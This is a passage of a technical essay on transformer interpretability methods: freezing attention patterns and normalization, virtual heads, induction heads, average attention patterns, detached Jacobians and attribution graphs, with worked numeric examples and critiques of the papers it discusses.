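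In their other experiment, on mean subtraction, they trained a one-layer transformer to name the most frequent token in a sequence, a task it can solve by attending to all tokens equally. With mean subtraction, every key is orthogonal to $\mathbf 1$, so a query along $\mathbf 1$ gives them all the same score, and the trained queries did turn toward that direction. Models without mean subtraction also learned the task but took three times as many steps. As they acknowledge, this benefit comes from the linear half of LayerNorm.

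Yang and colleagues observe that LayerNorm is sometimes a complication and sometimes essential in proofs about what transformers can compute. Researchers have documented a role for it in trained GPT-2 models that is simpler than any of the constructions in those proofs. Some neurons in the last MLP, called confidence neurons, write long vectors that affect all the logits about equally. These vectors raise the final LayerNorm scale, which shrinks the differences between the logits and makes the prediction less confident. Baroni and colleagues found that the neurons lose this effect when the scale is a constant.

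## Freezing attention patterns

An attention head is linear once its attention pattern is fixed, and Elhage and colleagues use this fact to make a whole attention-only model (a transformer without MLPs) linear. They describe running the model twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second imposes the recorded patterns, so the queries, keys and softmax no longer have any effect. Both runs produce identical output. If the text is then changed while the recorded patterns are kept, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

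Freezing the attention patterns makes a model exactly linear only if it has no LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues study small models that do have LayerNorm, but they leave its division out of their equations. Making a real model linear also requires freezing the LayerNorm scales. In Elhage and colleagues' models, positional information enters only through the queries and keys, so freezing the patterns fixes its whole effect. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to the residual stream, which contributes a constant to the logits and makes the frozen model affine.

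### Expanding a model into paths

Write $t$ for the text, with each token as a vector that has a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 elsewhere. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns these vectors into the starting residual stream $x$. Let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix and, for each head, let $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$. In this notation, the head's output is

$$h(x)=(A\otimes W_{OV})\,x,\qquad h(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}W_{OV}\,x_j.$$

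Composing two such maps multiplies their left factors together and their right factors together, so $(A\otimes W)(B\otimes V)=AB\otimes WV$.

A one-layer model embeds the tokens, adds the head outputs to the stream and unembeds the result:

$$T(t)=(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\sum_hA^h\otimes W^h_{OV}\Big)(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E)\,t.$$

Multiplying this out gives a sum with one term for each route from the input tokens to the logits:

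$$T(t)=\Big(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E+\sum_hA^h\otimes W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\Big)t.$$

If every $A^h$ is constant, everything in the brackets is constant and $T$ is linear in $t$. The first term, the direct path, doesn't move information between positions, so it can only express which token tends to follow which. In the other terms, a head copies information from an earlier token and raises or lowers the logits of certain next tokens.

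For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each product $W_UW_{OV}W_E$ is a table with about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry gives the change in an output token's logit if the head attends to a given source token. Elhage and colleagues looked up the largest entries and found that most heads in their one-layer models mainly copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit. They also found errors that occur because the attention pattern is computed separately from the information the head moves. A head that attends from "in" and from "at" back to "keep", and raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay", makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely. It must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

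With a second layer there is a third kind of term:

$$\sum_{h_1,h_2}A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\otimes W_UW^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}W_E.$$

A first-layer head can move information to a position, and a second-layer head can then move it on from there. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because the product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ acts as an attention pattern of its own. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two. Twelve such layers would have $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion.

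### A three-token example

In a small example, the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the text is "a b a". A blank start token with a zero vector precedes the text so that heads can attend to it harmlessly. Each vector in the residual stream has two slots with three entries each. The embedding writes the token's identity into the first slot, and the unembedding reads the logits from that same slot.

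The model has one head in each layer. Head 1 always attends to the previous position and copies that token's identity into the second slot. Head 2 compares the first slot at the current position with the second slot at every position up to it. The score is 3.3 if the two slots match and 0 otherwise. Head 2 then copies the first slot of the positions it attends to, multiplied by 5.

At the final a, head 2's scores are 3.3 for b, because the token before b is a, and 0 for the start token, the first a and the final a. Since $e^{3.3}$ is about 27, the softmax weights are $27/30=0.90$ for b and 0.033 for each of the other three positions. The logits at the last position are then the following sum.

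| Path | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 2 only | 0.33 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Head 1, then head 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.33 | 4.50 | 0 |

Given an input in which b follows a once, the model predicts b with probability 0.95. With the attention patterns frozen, the logits are $t_3+5(0.033\,t_1+0.90\,t_2+0.033\,t_3)$, which is linear in the three tokens. Replacing the middle token with c therefore moves its contribution of 5 × 0.90 = 4.50 from b's logit to c's.

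### Measuring how much each kind of path contributes

Elhage and colleagues also used frozen patterns to measure how much a two-layer model relies on its virtual attention heads. One can't simply set these to zero, because they exist only as terms in the expansion and not as activations anywhere in the model. Computing the terms one by one would be very slow. They instead ran the model several times and controlled what each head could read:

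1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it with those patterns imposed. Save each head's output but add zeros to the stream in its place. The logits now come from the direct path alone. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The heads computed those earlier outputs from bare embeddings, so this run includes the paths through one head and no longer ones. Record the loss.
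4. Repeat. Each further run admits paths one head longer, and in a two-layer model the fourth run reproduces the full model.

The difference between successive losses is the marginal contribution of each path length. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that in a two-layer model, the paths through two heads, called virtual heads, had a "pretty small marginal effect". The paper then splits the single-head paths by layer and concludes that the second-layer heads are the most worth studying. It predicts that virtual heads will matter more in larger models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

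Every run uses the attention patterns from the original forward pass, which already include the first layer's effect on the second layer's patterns. The experiment therefore measures only what moves through the values. In the three-token example, the loss on b is 1.55 nats for the direct path and 0.05 once single-head paths are added. Adding the two-head path doesn't change the loss, and head 1 contributes nothing on its own. But deleting head 1 and letting head 2 recompute its pattern raises the loss to 2.38 nats, because head 2 no longer has a match and attends to all four positions equally. Elhage and colleagues likewise caution that their own result has no bearing on how heads affect each other's queries and keys.

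For these other interactions, they used the weights to measure how much each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. They multiplied the first head's output matrix by the second head's query, key or value matrices and compared the norm of the product with the norms of its factors. Their original diagram showed one significant connection, from a head that attends to the previous token into the keys of several second-layer heads. They later found a bug in their software, which had cyclically reordered the matrices in the products to save time. This preserves the eigenvalues but not the norm. The corrected diagram still shows the original connection but also more interaction than before, including two second-layer heads that also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug didn't affect the paper's other diagrams or its loss measurements.

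### Induction heads

The second-layer heads in that diagram are induction heads, and head 2 in the three-token example is a minimal version of one. An induction head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's logit. If there was no earlier occurrence, it attends to the start of the text and has little effect. Elhage and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the correct tokens.

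The mechanism depends on a product that freezing removes. Write $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$. A second-layer head's score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, where both vectors already contain the outputs of the first layer. With 12 first-layer heads, each vector is a sum of 13 parts (the embedding and the heads), so the score is a sum of 169 products. The one that matters for induction pairs the current token's embedding with the output of the previous-token head:

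$$e_i^\top\,W_{QK}\,W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\,e_{j-1}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$. If the matrix in the middle gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to $j$ whenever the token before $j$ equals the current one. Elhage and colleagues checked the eigenvalues of this matrix and of the matrix that governs copying, since positive eigenvalues are a rough sign of matching and copying. The eigenvalues of both matrices were strongly positive for all the induction heads.

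Replacing single tokens in the three-token example shows when frozen patterns give the right answer. The logits are for a, b and c, in that order.

| Text | Patterns recomputed | Patterns frozen from "a b a" |
|---|---|---|
| a b a | 1.33, 4.50, 0 | 1.33, 4.50, 0 |
| a c a | 1.33, 0, 4.50 | 1.33, 0, 4.50 |
| c b a | 2.25, 1.25, 1.25 | 1.17, 4.50, 0.17 |

Changing the middle token changes what head 2 copies but not where it attends, so the frozen model is exactly right. Head 2 attends to b because of the first token, so changing that token lowers the true probability of b from 0.95 to 0.21, while the frozen model keeps it at 0.95. Someone analyzing the model with frozen patterns would conclude that the first token hardly matters, even though the prediction depends on it.

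Gradient-based methods wouldn't necessarily do better here. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated, so these methods also assign low attribution to the token that made the match possible.

Induction probably matters in larger models too. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) hypothesizes that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Its evidence is causal for small attention-only models but only correlational for larger models with MLPs. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, supplied causal evidence for two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Disabling a small share of the induction heads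 lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to near chance. On ordinary language tasks, it removed most of the benefit of examples in the prompt. They also blocked specific induction patterns in the attention weights, which tests more directly whether it matters where these heads attend.

### Imposing average patterns

Freezing a model's attention patterns on the original text doesn't change its output, so testing how much the model relies on adapting its patterns to the text requires patterns from another source. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend*, averaged each head's pattern over many texts and used that average for every input. Tokens still receive information from other positions, but always in the same proportions.

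They tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in two sizes each. These models are encoders, which read a whole text in both directions and predict missing words, and they have an MLP in every block. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained a small classifier on the internal vectors to perform six language tasks. Replacing the attention patterns in all heads with average ones lowered scores by 8% on average and by at most 20%. Replacing the patterns in only half of the heads, chosen by a learned estimate of which needed their own patterns least, caused no major drop in almost all cases and sometimes improved scores.

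The drop is small partly because these tasks don't need much attention to begin with. Hassid and colleagues also set the attention weights to zero, which removes the heads altogether. These are the results for the smaller RoBERTa:

| Task | Original | Average patterns | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrase detection | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
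| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference between two sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Averaged over the six tasks, the scores are 0.81, 0.75 and 0.63, so average patterns recover about two thirds of what attention adds. This is a crude summary because the tasks use different metrics. For named entities, average patterns recover nearly all of the gain, perhaps because the classifier mostly needs the neighbouring words. In about 90% of the average patterns, each token attends mainly to itself or its neighbours. For inference between two sentences, where the relevant words can be anywhere, average patterns recover only a quarter of the gain.

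Performance fell more on predicting missing words, the task most of these models were trained on. Hassid and colleagues report that log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 for the three smaller models, which multiplies perplexity by 2.7 to 4.5 if the logarithm is natural. They suspect that the models are too specialized in this task to tolerate the change, and point to ELECTRA, an encoder trained on a different objective, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting words even with its own patterns, so its performance had less room to fall. That would also fit their finding that, across the tasks, average patterns hurt stronger models more than weaker ones.

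The result probably doesn't carry over to induction heads. The position of the earlier match differs between texts, so an average pattern spreads the attention thinly over all the possible positions. In the three-token example, head 2 with equal weights everywhere predicts b with a probability of 0.09. A model can therefore have many heads whose patterns are almost constant and a few for which a constant pattern is useless, and the mean score over a set of tasks gives little information about these few.

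### Explaining the patterns as well

Freezing attention patterns leaves out the interesting computation, which is how the model forms those patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) raises this objection to earlier work, also from Anthropic, that drew attribution graphs. These graphs trace how features (directions in a model's activations that stand for recognizable concepts) influence each other on a given prompt, and they used frozen attention patterns to keep the influences linear. The paper reports that the missing information made the graphs useless for many prompts.

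One example is a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with another "Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The old graph had a strong link from the first "Sally" to the output. That link is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

Their remedy uses the fact that scores before the softmax are bilinear: linear in the query-side vector if the key side is fixed, and the other way round. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features. If the query position has features $f_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the key position has features $g_n$ with strengths $b_n$, the score is

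$$s=\sum_{m,n}a_m\,b_n\;f_m^\top W_{QK}\,g_n+\text{(bias and error terms)}.$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues still use the frozen pattern to decide which heads to examine. For each link in the graph, they compute how much each head carries by multiplying its attention weight by the strength of the connection through its OV circuit. They then use the formula for $s$ to explain why the main heads attended where they did.

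In the Aunt Sally prompt, the scores of the relevant heads came from two kinds of interaction, one favouring names in general and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads, which link a first name to the title before it, had carried the information that Sally is an aunt to the "Sally" token. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads and left the values unchanged. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt.

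They needed to change so many heads because others seemed to compensate. When one head stopped attending to "Sally", heads in later layers began to. With the patterns of all the other heads frozen, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. Freezing patterns can therefore also exaggerate how much a model depends on a particular head, because the other heads can't adjust.

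A question about bananas strengthens the objection. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the links in the graph led back to rather similar features on the word "banana", which didn't clearly explain why the answers differed. The difference was in which heads carried the information, since one set attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The answer here depends almost entirely on how the attention pattern is chosen, which a linear account of the values misses.

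Kamath and colleagues explain the attention score, but they acknowledge that the pattern also depends on competition between positions. In the three-token example, b has a score of 3.3 and a weight of 0.90. If one of the other positions also scored 3.3, the weight on b would fall to 0.48, even though every term in b's score would be the same. Their method gives the scores at all positions, but someone still has to search them by hand for the competing positions that matter. The method also replaces any normalization before the queries and keys with a linear approximation.

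Other papers find the relevant directions without autoencoders. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the query-key space into a few interpretable parts and computes how much of each attention score those parts leave unexplained. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional signals, written by earlier components, that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

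In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) return to a single linear graph but use it to trace credit for a logit backward through the model, holding the attention patterns, MLP activations and LayerNorm scales constant. When credit reaches an attention head, they send a third to the components that supplied the values, and a third each to those that built the query and those that built the key, in proportion to what each component contributed to the score. In the three-token example, head 1 supplies the whole matching score for b, so it would get all of the credit that passes through b's key, whereas tracing only the values gives it none.

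Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Earlier researchers had worked out the circuit for this task by intervening on individual connections, including one from previous-token heads into the keys of induction heads. When Chen and colleagues traced credit back from the induction heads through their keys, the previous-token heads appeared in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3 among the contributing heads. Another group of heads in the circuit steers the final heads away from the repeated name by changing their queries. This group ranked first on the query side and only tenth on the key side, which agrees with the interventions.

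Chen and colleagues also scored how strongly each component affects the attention scores of later heads, and compared this with the rise in perplexity when they removed the component's output from the inputs to later attention layers. Within each layer of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between 0.72 and 0.86. The corresponding test on MLPs gave higher correlations, from 0.86 to 0.96. They attribute the difference to the less direct route through attention patterns.

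The equal thirds are a convention, though, and credit isn't the same as causal effect. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt. Chen and colleagues could tell them apart from the components that matter for the task only by comparing with prompts in which no name is repeated. On those prompts, the credit of the task components dropped and that of the first layer hardly changed. A component's share of a score also doesn't determine how much the attention would change without it. In the three-token example, raising b's score from 0 to 3.3 lifts its weight from 0.25 to 0.90, but a second component that added another 3.3 would lift it only to 0.996. Each component would get half of the credit on the key side, but removing either one alone would lower the weight by less than 0.1.

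## Freezing every nonlinear factor for one input

Most language models have MLPs and normalization as well as attention, so freezing the attention patterns isn't enough to make them linear. Golden (2025) also freezes the nonlinear factors in the MLPs and normalization in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. For a single text, this gives a set of matrices that turn the input embeddings into the model's final output vector, with no error beyond rounding.

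### Three substitutions

The method relies on a property that attention, normalization and activation functions such as SiLU have in common. Each computes $M(x)\,x$, where $M(x)$ is a matrix that depends on the input. Freezing $M$ makes the operation linear. With a star for recorded values and the gain left out, the substitutions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} &\;\to\; \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x^*)}\\
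z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z) &\;\to\; z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z^*)\\
\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}(x)\,W_V x_j &\;\to\; \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}(x^*)\,W_V x_j
\end{aligned}
$$

GELU works the same way, with $\Phi(z^*)$ in place of the sigmoid. In a gated MLP, Golden freezes the whole gate, $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}v^*)$, and keeps the up projection $W_{\text{up}}v$ as the linear factor.

In practice he marks the frozen factors with PyTorch's "detach" operation, which makes automatic differentiation treat them as constants. This changes the derivatives but not the output. Differentiating the output vector $y$ with respect to each input embedding then gives one matrix per input token, and together these reproduce the output:

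$$y^*=\sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*.$$

Golden calls $J^+$ the detached Jacobian. The vector $y$ is what the model passes to the unembedding at the last position. In Llama 3.2 3B, each $J_i^+$ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. The formula requires a model without additive biases, such as Llama. The biases in GPT-2 would add a constant to $y$ that doesn't appear in any derivative.

He tested the formula on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, and on versions of DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. On the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstruction differed from the true output by less than one part in $10^{13}$ in double precision. That is a few hundred times the rounding error of a single operation, about what one would expect from a long chain of operations. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, gave a vector far from the output. On a single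 GPU, computing the full set of matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B.

### Why the ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output

A single RMSNorm is enough to see the problem. Take the input $(1,7)$, with gain 1 and $\epsilon$ ignored. Its root mean square is $\sqrt{50/2}=5$, so the output is $(0.2,\,1.4)$. The ordinary Jacobian and the frozen one are

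$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.196&-0.028\\-0.028&0.004\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^+=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $J$ by the input gives $(0,0)$, and multiplying $J^+$ by it gives $(0.2,\,1.4)$. The first product must be zero because a function's Jacobian times its input is the rate at which the output changes as the input is scaled up, and scaling the input does not change RMSNorm's output.

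More generally, if multiplying the input by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$, then $Jx=k\,f(x)$. ReLU networks without biases have $k=1$, so their ordinary Jacobian reproduces the output. Golden takes the idea from image-denoising networks of this kind. RMSNorm has $k=0$. A SwiGLU unit with a large positive gate has $k$ close to 2, so $Jx$ is about twice the output.

The failure of the ordinary Jacobian is therefore weak evidence that a model is very nonlinear. Even $f(x)=x+5$ fails this test, since its derivative times $x$ is only $x$. The ordinary Jacobian is meant for predicting changes, and at that it does better than the frozen one. Suppose the second entry of the example grows from 7 to 7.7:

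| | Matrix times the input $(1,7)$ | Change in output when 7 becomes 7.7 |
|---|---|---|
| True RMSNorm | (0.2, 1.4) | (−0.018, 0.002) |
| Ordinary Jacobian | (0, 0) | (−0.020, 0.003) |
| Frozen denominator | (0.2, 1.4) | (0, 0.140) |

The product rule explains the difference. A small change $dx$ changes the output by

$$d\big(M(x)\,x\big)=M\,dx+(dM)\,x,$$

and freezing $M$ drops the second term. Since that term is proportional to the change, the frozen map's relative error doesn't vanish for small changes. The ordinary Jacobian includes both terms, and its relative error does vanish.

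### What an exact reconstruction can prove

Highly nonlinear functions allow the same exactness. If we write $x^3$ as $x^2\cdot x$ and freeze $x^2$ at its value for $x=3$, we get the linear map $9x$. This map is exact at 3, where it gives 27, but at 4 it gives 36 instead of 64. For any nonzero input vector $x^*$ and any output $y^*$, the matrix $y^*x^{*\top}/\|x^*\|^2$ maps $x^*$ to $y^*$, whatever function produced $y^*$.

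An error of $10^{-13}$ thus confirms that the code froze the right quantities and that nothing in the model adds a constant. It doesn't show how much the softmax, the activation function or the normalization contributes. Golden describes transformers as globally nonlinear and the map as "pointwise" linear, meaning valid only at the input for which he computed it. He writes that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away.

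He adds that this matters less for language models than it might seem, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and nobody needs to know what happens between them. That is fair if the aim is to describe one prediction. But the obvious question about a prediction is how it would change with a different word, and replacing a word changes the embedding a lot. In the three-token example, freezing the attention patterns already led to badly wrong answers to such a question. The detached Jacobian freezes the activations and denominators as well as the attention patterns.

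The map also isn't unique. Suppose a single SwiGLU unit's gate takes the first entry of the input and its up projection takes the second. For the input $(2,3)$, the unit computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(2)\times3=1.76\times3=5.28$. Freezing the gate gives the linear map $1.76\,v_2$, which attributes the whole output to the second entry. But $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, so we could equally freeze the sigmoid and the up projection. That gives the map $0.88\times3\,v_1=2.64\,v_1$, which also outputs 5.28 but attributes all of it to the first entry. Every weighted average of the two maps also gives 5.28 for this input.

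For a whole model, many different matrices can reproduce the output for a given input. With a single input token, reproducing the output of Llama 3.2 3B puts 3,072 conditions on a matrix with 9.4 million entries. Golden's choice is sensible because it follows the route by which information moves from the embeddings to the output and treats everything that regulates this route as fixed. Other choices are possible, as they are for Chen and colleagues' rule of dividing credit equally between queries, keys and values. Any conclusion drawn from the entries of the matrix, rather than from its product with the input, depends on which matrix is chosen.

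### The low-rank finding

Golden's main empirical result concerns the structure of these matrices. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of directions, one in the input and one in the output, with a singular value $S_k$ that measures how strongly the matrix carries each input direction over to its partner. He summarizes the singular values with the stable rank,

$$R=\frac{\sum_k S_k^2}{S_{\max}^2},$$

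which is 1 if a single pair does all the work and 3,072 if 3,072 pairs are equally strong. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 means that the strongest pair accounts for 99% of the sum of squares.

The strongest directions often correspond to recognizable words. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Its strongest output directions decode to "most" and "first", and its input directions decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that have no clear connection to the text. Qwen 3 14B predicts "only". Its directions decode to intelligible words from about layer 25, starting with words related to bridges and roads and later including "only".

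The construction doesn't guarantee a low rank. If the blocks added nothing to the residual stream, only the residual connection and the final normalization would remain. With equal gains, the matrix for the last token would be a multiple of the identity, with a stable rank of 3,072. The measured values therefore show that on these phrases the frozen layers amplify a few directions far more than the rest. Some of this is expected, because multiplying many matrices together tends to favour a few directions even when the matrices are random. Golden finds that the stable rank of the cumulative map falls steadily with depth, while the maps of individual layers have a large peak in dimensionality near the end. A comparison with an untrained model of the same shape would help show how much of the effect comes from training.

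Golden's conclusion that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces seems too strong. The stable rank is insensitive to weak directions. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of only 2. Different texts also have different matrices, so each could be nearly rank one while the model as a whole uses thousands of directions. More seriously, the matrix leaves out whatever determined the frozen factors. In the SwiGLU example with the gate frozen, the first entry of the input has a coefficient of zero, even though changing its sign would nearly switch the unit off.

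He also tried the matrices on new texts. For the phrase "The Golden Gate", he computed the detached Jacobian up to an intermediate layer, applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into that layer's activations:

$$\lambda\,f(x_{\text{new}})+(1-\lambda)\,J^+(x_{\text{steer}})\,x_{\text{new}}.$$

Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. A Llama and a Gemma model also mentioned the bridge, which the Gemma model made the title of a Broadway show. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture real semantic content. But the experiment is a pilot with three examples, and the low rank suggests a simpler explanation. A matrix with one dominant output direction returns roughly that direction, up to sign and length, for almost any input, so applying it is close to adding a fixed "bridge" vector.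 That can make a model mention the bridge even if the frozen map poorly describes how the model would process the new text.

### Attribution graphs

The detached Jacobian of a whole model combines all the routes from a token to the output in one matrix, and it doesn't explain why particular MLP units were active. Attribution graphs break the computation into steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced these graphs, which Kamath and colleagues later extended. It freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators as Golden does, but handles the MLPs differently.

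In place of the MLPs, Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP outputs with a large set of features, of which only a hundred or so are active on any token. The features of layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$, and the imitation of an MLP's output adds up contributions from the features of its own layer and all earlier ones:

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

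JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the others to zero. Training minimizes the squared error of $\hat y^\ell$ plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

With the attention patterns and denominators frozen, a feature's input before the threshold is a linear function of the activations of earlier features. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

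$$E_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ sums over all the linear routes from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, through residual connections and the OV circuits of attention heads. One computes it with a Jacobian that treats the attention patterns, denominators and MLP outputs as constants. The links into a feature, including those from token embeddings, add up to its input.

Suppose a feature with activation 4 reaches a later feature only through a head that gives its position an attention weight of 0.5. If the product of the weight matrices along this route is 0.6 and the normalization divides by 2, the strength of the link is $4\times0.5\times0.6/2=0.6$. The 0.5 and the 2 apply only to this prompt.

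The thresholds remain nonlinear, which is an advantage over freezing an MLP's gates because the graph can help explain whether a feature is active by showing which earlier features raised its input. However, the transcoder only approximates the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues first ran the 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced and nothing frozen. With the largest transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure would presumably be higher on easier text. Each replaced layer's errors also feed into the next layer, where they can compound.

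To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back, as a constant, the difference between each MLP's true output and its imitation. These error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing links but no incoming ones. With the error terms added and the attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen, all the activations and logits match the original model exactly.

As with the detached Jacobian, the match follows from the construction. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would match perfectly, because the error terms would contain the entire MLP outputs, but the graph would explain nothing about those outputs. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. They note that an exact match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms, so they test the graphs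 by intervening on the original model.

### Testing the graphs by intervention

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output through features that promote the right letter in the right place. To test a group of features, the researchers reversed the sign of their activations over a range of layers and let the later MLPs respond. Reversing the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as the graph predicts.

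The clearest numerical test was an addition problem, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph separates a path that computes the last digit from others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a last digit of 6, the last-digit path was severely disrupted, but the size estimate stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. They describe the interventions as qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

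These tests can expose errors in the transcoder, since the later MLPs recompute their outputs, but not errors from freezing attention, because the researchers kept the attention patterns at their original values during the interventions. In the graph for the acronym prompt, for example, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the answer, although the model has to account for the N that is already there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by changing where heads attend. If so, an intervention with fixed patterns would also make the word look unimportant.

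The graphs become readable only after pruning, which removes the weaker nodes. With the default settings, pruning makes a graph ten times smaller and further reduces the share of the behaviour it explains, by 20%.

### The same method in 2026

Other groups have since applied this linear accounting to different models and questions. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, used it to study how image models recognize icons for abstract ideas. They trained a separate transcoder for each MLP in the vision encoders CLIP and DINO, used the same formula to compute links between features, and treated LayerNorm as a linear scaling. Features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects came before those for the abstract idea. In a picture of a flaming face, for example, a feature for "fire" could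 lead to one for "angry".

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs that end at the score of a linear probe instead of a logit. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, from the residual stream. Its score is the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector, so the same accounting applies, and a graph can show how a model represents a concept that its answer never mentions.

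They built both kinds of graph for each prompt, then removed the features that appeared in only one. The table gives the average probe score afterwards and the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

| Features removed | Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 41.9 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
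| Only in the probe graph | 41.3 (0%) | 29.8 (25%) | −0.10 (0%) | 0.11 (0%) |
| Only in the logit graph | 101.8 (100%) | 41.8 (100%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.09 (100%) |

For toxicity, the separation is clear in both Gemma and Llama. Removing the probe's features lowers the score without changing the answer, while removing the logit's features changes the answer but not the score. For truthfulness, the separation is weaker in Gemma, and in Llama removing the probe's features has no visible effect on the score. Palit and colleagues describe the separation as consistent across the two models, but the Llama result for truthfulness doesn't support this.

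When the removals work, they show that graphs built with frozen attention patterns and denominators can identify features that matter to the running model. This test is less demanding than the addition problem, because a graph can identify the right features even if its link strengths are quite inaccurate.

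## How much LayerNorm matters in unmodified models

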